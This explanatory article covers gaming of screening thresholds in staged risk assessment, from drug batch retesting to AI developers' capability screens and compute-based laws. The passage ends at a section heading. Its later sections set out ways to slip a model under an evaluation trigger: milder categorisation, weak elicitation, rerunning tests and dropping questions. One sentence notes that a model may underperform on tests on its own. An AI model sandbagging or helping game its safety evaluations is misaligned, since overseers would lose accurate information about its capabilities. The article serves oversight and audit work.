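# Gaming of preliminary screening thresholds in staged risk assessment

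## What is a screening threshold, and what counts as gaming one?

A screening threshold is the result on a quick, inexpensive test that triggers a slower, more expensive assessment. Doctors, chemicals regulators and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all use such thresholds. They give every case the quick test and reserve the longer assessment for cases that reach the threshold. The party responsible for a case therefore benefits from a score just below the threshold, because it avoids the longer assessment and the risk of an unwelcome finding. That party often does the scoring as well.

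The *screen* is the first step, which takes little effort and determines whether anything more follows. The *trigger* is the value or answer on the screen that requires a *full assessment*, the detailed and laborious second stage. A *miss* is a case that the screen lets through but a full assessment would have found dangerous. The trigger should lie some way below the level at which a case becomes dangerous. In their safety policies, AI companies call that higher level a *capability threshold*, a degree of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

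Assessors work in stages mostly to save time and effort. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a rough comparison of what different tests require. Developers can compare a new model with older ones on automated tests within days. Testing whether it has a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck to serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating a whole attack, in which novices work through a harmless stand-in for the real steps with and without the model's help, is "extremely resource intensive", and the Forum doubts that it is feasible, or even informative, for every model. Staging also helps when there are many things to assess. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Exposure Assessment Tools by Tiers and Types*, cites a Canadian programme with 23,000 substances to consider.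 If most are harmless, fully assessing every one would put most of the effort into substances that didn't need it.

### How the screen limits the whole system

Take 100 cases, of which 10 are dangerous. The screen flags 8 of those 10, or 80%. Assessors then carry out the full assessment on the flagged cases and recognise 95% of the dangerous ones among them. Since 95% of 8 is 7.6, the two stages together catch 76% of the dangerous cases on average. In general:

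share caught = share the screen flags × share the full assessment recognises among those flagged

*Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (Gass, 2020), a paper on tests for tropical diseases, multiplies the same percentages in the other order. If a first test finds 95% of infections and a second finds 80% of those, the overall figure is again 76%.

If the second stage were perfect, the total would rise only from 76% to 80%, because two dangerous cases never reach the assessors. If instead the screen flagged only half of the dangerous cases, the total would drop to 47.5%, even with the assessors working as well as before. Gass points out that her formula assumes independent tests, and two tests that rely on similar signs will often fail on the same cases. This overlap can change the total, but it cannot raise it above the share of dangerous cases that the screen flags.

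The multiplication is symmetrical, so a full assessment that recognised only half of the real cases it received would also do great damage. But the full assessment corrects the screen's false alarms, which costs some money, while nobody looks again at the cases the screen misses. *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations*, a case–control study of two cancer tests, reports figures for both effects. It compared people known to have cancer with people known not to. When the researchers gave a second test to everyone who was positive on the first, false alarms fell from 9.0% of the people without cancer to 0.7%, but the share of cancers found also fell, from 49.9% to 39.9%. The second test could only remove positives, both true and false, so it could not recover the half of the cancers that the first had missed.

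Testers could retest the negatives instead of the positives, and *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* compares the two arrangements. Where most cases are negative, though, retesting them gives up most of the saving. In medicine, it is also often unacceptable or unethical, as well as costly, to give the reference test to people who screened negative, according to *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*. The people who run a two-stage scheme can therefore count their false alarms from their own records, but they have to estimate their misses.

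### Why the first stage should be the more cautious one

A case that stops at the screen never gets the full assessment, so the decision about it is made with less information. The screen should therefore be more cautious than the full assessment, so that doubtful cases go forward.

Lowering the trigger creates more work for assessors. If the screen in the example also flags 18 of the 90 harmless cases, assessors carry out 26 full assessments instead of 100. If a lower trigger makes the screen flag 95% of the dangerous cases and 36 of the harmless ones, assessors carry out 45 or 46 full assessments, still under half of the original 100, and the share of dangerous cases caught rises from 76% to about 90%. These figures are invented, and the trade-off in real screens may be better or worse.

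Regulators of chemicals have built the rule into a system of tiers. In the first tier, as EPA describes it, assessors use simple calculations, default values and deliberately pessimistic assumptions to estimate a high-end exposure, roughly that of the most exposed tenth of people. They can stop if the substance looks safe even at that exposure. Otherwise, they collect data from the actual site or use better models, which usually lowers the estimate. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Opinion on the state of the science on pesticide risk assessment* sets out the general principles that lower tiers take less effort and are more conservative, higher tiers are more realistic, and all tiers serve the same protection goal. The authority's *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* has a screening step that yields a higher exposure estimate than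 the tier after it. Under the same guidance, if the first tier cannot exclude a high risk and nobody supplies a refinement, that conclusion stands.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, applies the same thinking in its template policy for developers, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. Low-cost tests come first, and their limits are "set conservatively to err on the side of safety". The Frontier Model Forum explains that missing a harmful capability has more serious consequences than testing a model that turns out to be harmless.

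First-tier tools should overestimate exposure, but they sometimes underestimate it. Schlueter and Tischer (2020), in *Validity of Tier 1 Modelling Tools and Impacts on Exposure Assessments*, review checks on the software that companies use to estimate workers' exposure under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law. In one comparison from Lund University, 31% of measured exposures exceeded the estimate of a first-tier tool, against 3% for a more advanced one, although the first-tier tool should be the more cautious of the two. Results are mixed, however, and in a simulated spray-painting job an earlier version of the same first-tier tool overestimated exposure by a factor of 3.6. A Korean comparison of three tools is more worrying for screening, because all three tended to overestimate low exposures and underestimate the high ones that a screen exists to find.

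### Chance, honest error, avoidance and gaming

Those tools could fail without anyone cheating, and a score can also land just under a trigger without cheating. This can happen by *chance*, because measurements vary and some cases will lie just below any line. It can also result from *honest error*, when someone miscalculates or sets up the test badly. In *avoidance*, the people responsible change the case itself so that it really is under the trigger, which may or may not lower the risk. *Gaming* means choosing how a case is measured, described, timed or divided so that it falls under the trigger while its risk stays the same. Unlike chance and honest error, avoidance and gaming are deliberate attempts to get under the trigger. They differ in whether anything about the case has changed apart from its score.

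In a country where audits begin at 50 employees, firms may report 49 for different reasons. An owner who stops hiring at 49 to stay below the threshold is practicing avoidance. Whether this lowers any risk depends on what the audit is for, since accounts can be just as false with 49 employees as with 50. An owner who hires a fiftieth person but reports 49, or moves ten people into a second company that exists only on paper, is gaming the threshold. An owner who miscounts part-time staff has made an honest error, and plenty of firms have 49 employees for no particular reason.

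French firms face a similar incentive at 50 employees, though what they take on is a set of extra obligations, including a works council, rather than an audit. In 2012 France had 1,600 firms with 49 employees and only 600 with 50, according to figures from an employers' lobby in Canadian HR Reporter's *Weary French employers square up as Hollande takes on '50th worker' reform*. The lobby's explanation was that companies "just don't try to expand". Economists also interpret the cluster at 49 as avoidance. Gourio and Roys's *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* models the rules as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees plus a payroll tax for as long as it stays above that size, and estimates both from the distortion in firm sizes.

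The French policy institute IPP (2022) reported that the spike at 49 employees vanishes when the headcount comes from administrative records on individual employees instead of the employer's own declaration. This suggests that much of what had looked like avoidance was misreporting, although the reconstructed headcount may have errors of its own that would blur a genuine spike. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, examined the gap between the two headcounts statistically and institutionally and concluded that a large proportion of employers manipulate the size they declare. IPP suggests that employers can do this because the legal headcount is hard to calculate and not public, and because misreporting it seems to have few consequences.

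The second case is a tester who reruns a test until it passes. The standard example is drug manufacturing, which has the two-stage structure. A laboratory tests a batch, and a result outside the permitted limits obliges the firm to investigate, which can grow into a full review of production. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) that its inspectors have found firms repeating a test until they got a pass and then disregarding the failures without scientific justification, a practice known in the industry as "testing into compliance". If a bad batch fails four times out of five, five attempts give about a two-in-three chance of at least one pass. This is gaming because the repeated tests make a pass more likely without improving the batch.

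A second test can still be legitimate. An article in BioPharm International explains that when limits are set to cover 95% of normal variation, an acceptable product will fail about one time in twenty, and that retesting is a valid way to deal with this. In an FDA example, the limits are 90 to 110%, the first result is 89.5%, and seven retests all come out close to 99%. If a thorough investigation finds no fault in the laboratory or in production, the firm might reasonably release the batch. But if a first result of 89% is followed by retests of 90% and 91%, the retests tend to confirm the original failure, even though the average of all three, 90%, is within the limits.

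Whether a retest is honest therefore depends on the procedure around it. FDA wants firms to fix the maximum number of retests in advance, to set a result aside only when they have documented an event that can explain it, and otherwise to report every result, including failures. In the leading court case, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, decided by a federal court in New Jersey in 1993, both sides wanted a simpler rule. The government treated each single result outside the limits as a failed batch, while the manufacturer counted only failures that further tests had confirmed. The judge declined to adopt the government's definition. He found that a bad result may come from the laboratory, from a worker's or machine's mistake in production, or from the manufacturing process itself, and that only an investigation can identify which.

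Proof of gaming requires evidence of someone's purpose, which the score does not provide and even an investigation may not find. The employer with 49 declared staff can truthfully say that the counting rules are difficult, and the tester can truthfully say that one failure in twenty is a fluke. BioPharm International attributes the misuse of retesting to poor training in mathematics in some cases and to unethical efforts to avoid discarding batches in others, and both would leave much the same laboratory records. Many people probably fall between these two cases. They check an unwelcome result with great care and a welcome one hardly at all, and would sincerely deny that they had gamed anything.

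The harm from a weak screen does not depend on motive. In the worked example, a screen that flags half of the dangerous cases leaves the system catching 47.5% of them, whether the weakness came from a crude instrument, a tired analyst or a deliberate choice of test. Motive matters more for choosing a remedy. Training reduces honest error, and repeated measurement reduces the effect of chance, provided that someone keeps all the results. Neither does much to stop people who deliberately game the threshold, since they can adjust to a better instrument as they did to the old one.

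## Which AI developers and laws let a cheap first step decide whether a full assessment follows?

How easily a developer can adjust its score depends on what the screen measures and who takes the measurement. AI companies and lawmakers base their screens on very different things, from a description of the product to the number of calculations in a training run. In all the schemes below, the developer works out its own score, although a regulator or an outside reviewer can sometimes question it afterwards.

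The rules change quickly, so their dates matter. Anthropic dropped its numerical trigger in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its main safety policy later that year.

### Scoring a description of the product

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA screens the AI models it develops. During the design phase, NVIDIA scores each model on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The main entries on the scale are as follows.

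| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, recommendations, machine translation | Answers requests only |
| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, speech or image synthesis | Deterministic agent |
| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent |
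| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight |
| 5 | (no entry) | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval |

The highest of the three scores becomes the model's overall score, so a model with scores of 4, 1 and 1 gets a 4. A model with an overall score of 4 or 5 needs a detailed risk assessment, as well as approval from a business unit leader at 4 or an independent committee at 5. At 3, engineers document their safety measures and test results, with periodic review. At 1 and 2, they document only the test results.

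NVIDIA therefore has a published number, but it depends on how someone interprets words such as "distinct" and "undefined". Simkin and colleagues admit that such a simple method has known reliability problems. They still consider these factors a better guide to risk than the amount of computation used in training, the measure lawmakers chose.

Ordinary safety measures should not lower the initial score. The vision component of a self-driving car stays at 3 even if it sees perfectly and has backups. Restrictions on use can lower the score, however. NVIDIA could test a model under well-defined conditions and then use technical controls to prevent anyone from using it outside them, which might lower its score from 5 to 4. The model would still need a detailed assessment, but a business unit leader could approve it instead of a committee. The rule isn't limited to that reduction, so a restriction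 could presumably also lower a score from 4 to 3, at which point a detailed assessment is no longer required. If the restriction holds, this is avoidance, because the product itself has changed.

Safety measures do count in the detailed assessment, where NVIDIA scores each hazard separately:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, with higher values for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. The result lies between 1 and 64. Engineers then add controls and score the hazard again. In NVIDIA's example, blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of use and watermarking the output together cut the risk score for disinformation from 49 to 5. If controls like these also lowered the preliminary score, a developer could claim credit for them before anyone had checked that they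 work.

### Benchmark results

Other screens use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. The METR template for developers behind the frontier has two groups of benchmarks. One covers general ability, such as knowledge, mathematics and programming. The other covers abilities closer to particular dangers, such as understanding laboratory protocols or finding software vulnerabilities. The developer's fuller measures take effect if a model reaches the limit on any benchmark in either group, or if the developer has given it special training on chemical or biological data.

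METR leaves the limits in its template blank for each developer to fill in and gives reference scores as a guide. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 57.4%. The limits for dangerous abilities should be significantly below the scores of both human experts and the reference models. Those models date from 2024, so many ordinary models released later would probably fail a screen based on them. A developer adopting the template now would have to decide whether to update the comparison.

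The developer runs these tests itself, publishes the scores with each release and consults an outside auditor every three to six months. Once a model reaches a limit, the developer must look for tasks that a dangerous model could do but this one cannot, even after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and with the best available tools. An internal committee and an outside organisation then decide which dangerous capabilities the evidence rules out.

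In its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy, Magic, a company that builds coding models, set the trigger at 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Above that score, Magic promised to put a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place before substantial further development or public release. METR's template records 48.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from April to June 2024, so the trigger was close to the performance of a leading model at the time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Magic's policy among twelve existing ones, including a Google DeepMind version from September 2025, so Magic's policy was apparently still standing then. The list does not show whether any Magic model has reached 50%, or whether the trigger still applies.

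Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated February 2026, relies on benchmarks but gives no threshold scores. The benchmarks cover six general abilities, including scientific and mathematical reasoning, advanced software engineering, and autonomy, planning and tool use. Microsoft treats good results as "leading indicators" of dangerous abilities. It considers general benchmarks the most useful early sign currently available, and intends to move towards more direct tests of dangerous abilities as evaluations mature.

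Microsoft publishes rules for choosing the benchmarks. The best models should typically score below 70% on them, so that there is room to measure improvement. Each benchmark must measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. It also needs enough prompts to allow for random variation in a model's answers.

Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment, but Microsoft does not specify what score meets that description. The 70% rule may be part of the reason, because Microsoft has to replace its benchmarks as models improve, and a limit set for an old benchmark would not carry over to a new one. Without a set score, an outsider who had all the benchmark results still could not tell whether a model should have received the deeper assessment.

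Microsoft runs the screen during pre-training (initial training on large amounts of data), when pre-training ends, after the later training that refines the model, and before deployment. It repeats the screen at least every six months to catch capability gains from fine-tuning and added tools. It also screens a model after fine-tuning that uses more than one third of the computation used to train the base model. If another company built the base model and that figure is unknown, Microsoft sets the threshold at one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

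Microsoft's framework describes concerted efforts at *elicitation* only for the deeper assessment, where testers use fine-tuning, better prompts and suitable tools to bring out a model's best performance. Microsoft then rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and a model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before deployment. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators.

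In version 2.0 of its policy, from February 2025, Google DeepMind used the term "alert threshold" for the point at which a test result flags a model. The threshold is part of its early-warning evaluations, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold. A flagged model needs a response plan, usually including stronger security or limits on misuse. Version 2.0 did not give a figure for the alert threshold.

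Google DeepMind (2025) kept the early-warning evaluations in its September 2025 revision and described "holistic assessments" that build on them. These include a systematic search for risks, a comprehensive analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) and added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. Early-warning tests thus outlasted the version in which the alert threshold appeared, but an alert may no longer have exactly the same consequences.

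### From effective compute to judgement at Anthropic

Anthropic once had the clearest numerical rule among the large developers. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it tested models after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* and every three months. Version 2.0, in October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, meaning either four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

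Effective compute combines the amount of calculation in training with the efficiency of the training method:

increase in effective compute = increase in computation × increase in efficiency

A developer that doubles its computation and finds a method twice as efficient has quadrupled its effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computation and efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold increase. If growth is steady, effective compute triples in six months and takes about seven and a half months to quadruple, so the six-month rule would apply first. The fourfold rule would apply first if effective compute quadrupled in less than six months.

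Developers can count computation directly, but they have to estimate efficiency, for instance by calculating how much more computation an older method would have needed for the same performance. Although the threshold of four was public and precise, Anthropic therefore partly estimated the quantity it compared with that threshold.

Anthropic (2026) also records that one round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline because its teams were still refining their elicitation. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. METR's template instead uses the same two numbers to set when a developer already in the fuller process repeats it. The developer does so for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, and at least every six months.

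Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026. Under section 3.1 of version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. The report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause catastrophic harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It covers every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. A low score on a screen therefore does not exempt a released model from the next report, although Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together.

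Anthropic still screens models that it uses only internally. The report covers them if Anthropic determines that they could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. The relevant risks are "high-stakes misalignment", in which a widely trusted AI system carries out sabotage, and automated research and development. At a minimum, the report must include internal models that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

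Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis between reports in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models did, and it then has 30 days to publish. Section 3.1 does not define "significantly" with a number, and the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when the model acquires the relevant ability.

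A company that relies on judgement can consider evidence that a ratio of effective compute would leave out, and it can err on the side of more assessment. In February 2026, under its old policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out had become difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had already promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. But the word "significantly" would give a company just as much freedom to avoid this deeper work.

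Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. Anthropic must obtain outside review when a report covers models past the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers at the company, can request a review in other cases. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

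### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

OpenAI's process is harder to divide into a first screen and a full assessment. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has capability thresholds called High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Decoder describes the testing as automated procedures supplemented by in-depth reviews, which resembles a screen followed by a full assessment. But High and Critical are the capability levels that the tests are meant to detect, not triggers for the in-depth reviews.

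Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of cyber ability. The old categories were still in place on November 17, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a Preparedness Assessment with separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities.

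A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review required before each move to the next stage. Because the trigger is a development event instead of a score, a developer cannot avoid review with a low benchmark result, but it still decides when a model has changed stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes an earlier requirement for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) continues. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this.

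According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders also proposed that developers prove their safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. The proposal would base these levels on *perplexity*, a number that companies could share, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

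Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, which suits a screen, but it is a weak basis for comparing companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves enforcement open and does not yet bind anyone.

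### Training compute as a legal trigger

Legislators need a measure that works for companies with very different products and tests. The European Union, California and New York all use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a common type of language model, a rough estimate is:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

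Parameters are the adjustable values inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to train. A developer can easily calculate this number before training begins, without testing what the model can do, but it only indirectly reflects danger.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which places it in the class of models with "systemic risk". The model in the example would fall 10% short of this threshold. A developer whose model meets the condition must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model does not present systemic risks, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other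 grounds. Developers of models in this class must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the systemic risks.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its compute trigger at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes the original training and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and summarise its assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller companies above the compute level have lighter reporting duties. The statute leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer.

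New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature first passed combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with spending conditions, including more than $100 million in compute costs. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, with the same compute threshold and a $500 million revenue condition instead of the spending conditions. A company with a very large model but modest revenue can therefore fall outside the main duties in both states but still be fully covered in Europe.

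These laws also affect which models reach a company's own screen. Microsoft runs its leading-indicator benchmarks on every model covered by the three laws' frontier rules, and on its substantially fine-tuned models. Compute thus often determines which models take the benchmarks, and the benchmarks determine which models get the deeper assessment, so a dangerous model has to set off both triggers before anyone examines it fully. By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal compute thresholds, but its separate Preparedness Framework does not.

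The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, adds a further screen for models already classed as having systemic risk. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests. They choose when to run these, based for example on time, training compute, stage of development or wider user access. If the results are concerning, the signatory must investigate further, up to a full assessment. A model needs a full assessment before it first goes on the market regardless of these results, so the lighter tests mainly determine whether closer assessment follows during development and after release.

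The Code also exempts a developer from bringing in independent outside evaluators for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. It must also raise no materially different risk scenarios, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk. The threshold is the reference model's score, so it depends on which model the developer may choose as the reference and how thoroughly the developer tested it.

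### The schemes compared

The table covers the rules in the versions described above. Anthropic's earlier rule is historical, and METR's template binds only developers that adopt it.

| Scheme | What the developer measures | Trigger | Published number? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (Simkin and colleagues) | Use, capabilities and autonomy | Highest score is 4 or 5 | Yes | Detailed assessment and senior approval |
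| METR template | General and danger-related benchmarks, special training data | Any one limit reached, or special chemical or biological training | Left blank | Intensive evaluation and safeguards |
| Magic, 2024 | Coding benchmark | Above 50% on LiveCodeBench | Yes | Full dangerous-capability tests |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Six general abilities | "Frontier capabilities" | No score | Deeper assessment with elicitation |
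| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Early-warning evaluations | Alert threshold | No | Response plan |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Effective compute, time | Fourfold increase or six months of improvements | Yes | Comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Own judgement of capability and risk | "Significantly" above earlier models | No, apart from reporting dates | Inclusion in a Risk Report or a separate analysis |
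| OpenAI, November 2026 | Stage of development | Move to the next stage | No | Safety review |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Above 10^25 operations, or designation | Yes | Evaluation and risk reduction |
| EU Code of Practice | Lighter-touch evaluations | Results that give cause for concern | No | Deeper or full assessment |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, revenue | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million for the main duties | Yes | Published framework and assessment summaries |
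| New York RAISE Act | Training compute, revenue | Same levels as California, as amended | Yes | Similar duties from January 2027 |

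## How does a case come to score just under the trigger?

A developer that scores its own product makes many decisions before it has a number. It chooses the product's category, the prompts and tools for the test, which runs to report, which training work to include in a compute count, and when to treat an updated model as a new one. Outsiders see few of these decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals the precise test conditions, or whether a company softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

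Each of the seven routes below can bring a case under the trigger without making it safer. Most leave a trace, though a reviewer may need internal records to find it.

### Describing the case in a milder category

As a simple example, two engineers might fill in NVIDIA's published table as follows for an AI agent that writes reports, searches the web, runs code and manages a calendar.

| Criterion | First engineer | Score | Second engineer | Score |
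|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | No intended industry | 1 | No intended industry | 1 |
| Capabilities | Text generation | 2 | Wide variety of distinct capabilities | 4 |
| Autonomy | Non-deterministic agent | 3 | Non-deterministic agent | 3 |
| Overall (highest score) | | 3 | | 4 |

NVIDIA requires a detailed assessment at a score of 4 but not at 3. The example is hypothetical and is not an accusation that NVIDIA or its engineers have scored a product this way.

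The software is the same in both columns, so its risk is too. Both descriptions are true, since the agent does all its work by generating text. The autonomy row leaves a similar choice, because "autonomous agent with human oversight" might fit just as well and would score 4. In the row for intended use, an agent meant for defence scores 4, but a developer who names no industry gets the lowest score, 1, even though a defence ministry could use either agent.

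Simkin and colleagues do limit this freedom. They describe the table's entries as examples and score any frontier model at 5, so the choice of words matters most for capable models that fall short of the frontier. They also expect developers to record their assumptions about intended use, and NVIDIA stores the assessment data in its model cards. A reviewer can compare the score sheet with the sales page, the technical documentation and the list of tools the agent can use. If the sales page describes the product as an assistant for every task and the score sheet lists it as "text generation", someone should explain the difference.

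Legal categories can create the same incentive. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting trigger at 10^26 operations for most models but at 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warned that developers might limit the amount of biological data they use to avoid the stricter category. Leaving data out may weaken a model's biological abilities, which would make it avoidance. Adding unrelated text until the data is no longer primarily biological is closer to gaming, because all the biological data stays in and the trigger rises a thousandfold. The developer's training records would show the mixture, and perhaps when and why it changed.

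### Testing with weak elicitation

The same model can perform very differently depending on how testers prompt and equip it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities and includes an example with an invented model. The model averages 47.3% with standard prompts, 52.6% with extra scaffolding (software that guides a model through a task), and 63.7% with scaffolding, more generous limits and the best of five attempts. Elsewhere in the standard, an invented developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If that threshold applied to this test, the model would pass under the first two set-ups and need further testing under the third. Its abilities are the same in all three, and someone intent on misuse could try the strongest set-up.

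Scores can also depend on whether a test is multiple-choice or open-ended and on the order of the answer options, according to a warning from Anthropic reported in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. For one model report, OpenAI changed the ProtocolQA laboratory test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a developer that set its trigger using multiple-choice scores and then switched to the harder version would find it easier to stay under the trigger.

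Some companies' preliminary tests use weak elicitation by design. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that reserves "capability elicitation" for the in-depth tests that may follow the preliminary ones. Microsoft divides the work similarly. The screen takes less work this way, but the preliminary score will usually be below the model's best, so the trigger has to allow for the difference. One critic argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies elicit too little and share too little for outsiders to tell how much the weak elicitation matters.

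A reviewer needs to know the prompts, tools, time limits and any fine-tuning used, and roughly how many hours the testers spent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about how uncertainty in the elicitation set-up could affect scores and comparisons. The most direct check is to rerun the test with a stronger set-up, since a large jump in the score means the original was a poor guide to the model's ability. A model may also underperform on tests of its own accord, a possibility Anthropic raised in its 2026 risk report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

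### Repeating a test or dropping results

Language models give varying answers, so two runs of the same test rarely produce exactly the same score. Suppose a model's true score is one standard error above the trigger, where the standard error is the typical size of the random error in a single result. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single test will come out under the trigger about 16% of the time. If the developer runs the test several times and counts only the lowest result:

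chance of passing = 1 − (1 − 0.16)^number of tests

A model passes if it scores under the trigger and so escapes the full assessment. The chance that at least one result passes is about 40% with three tests, about half with four, and over 80% with ten, although repeated testing makes the model no safer. If the developer averaged three results instead, the chance of passing would fall to about 4%, because random errors tend to cancel out. Three tests can therefore make a mistaken pass much more or much less likely than a single test would, depending on which figure the developer reports.

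This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If most of the error comes from an unlucky choice of questions, rerunning the same questions won't help much, and the developer would have to switch to a new set.

Dropping questions can bring a score under the trigger, just as dropping runs can. A model that answers 52 out of 100 questions correctly is over a 50% trigger. If the testers discard five questions as ambiguous and the model had answered all five correctly, its score becomes 47 out of 95, or 49.5%. Testers should remove ambiguous questions, but preferably before they know how the model answered.

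Each run uses computing time and normally leaves a record in the logs, so a reviewer can compare the runs that took place with those in the report. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to publish the number of runs and questions, the method of choosing any subset, and suitable summary statistics. They expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases. The maximum deserves particular attention for a dangerous ability, because one very harmful answer may be enough.

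An open correction, by contrast, lets readers see what changed, why, and by how much. In a change log for its Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic disclosed that an improved check had flagged 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

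### Dividing the case or counting only part of it

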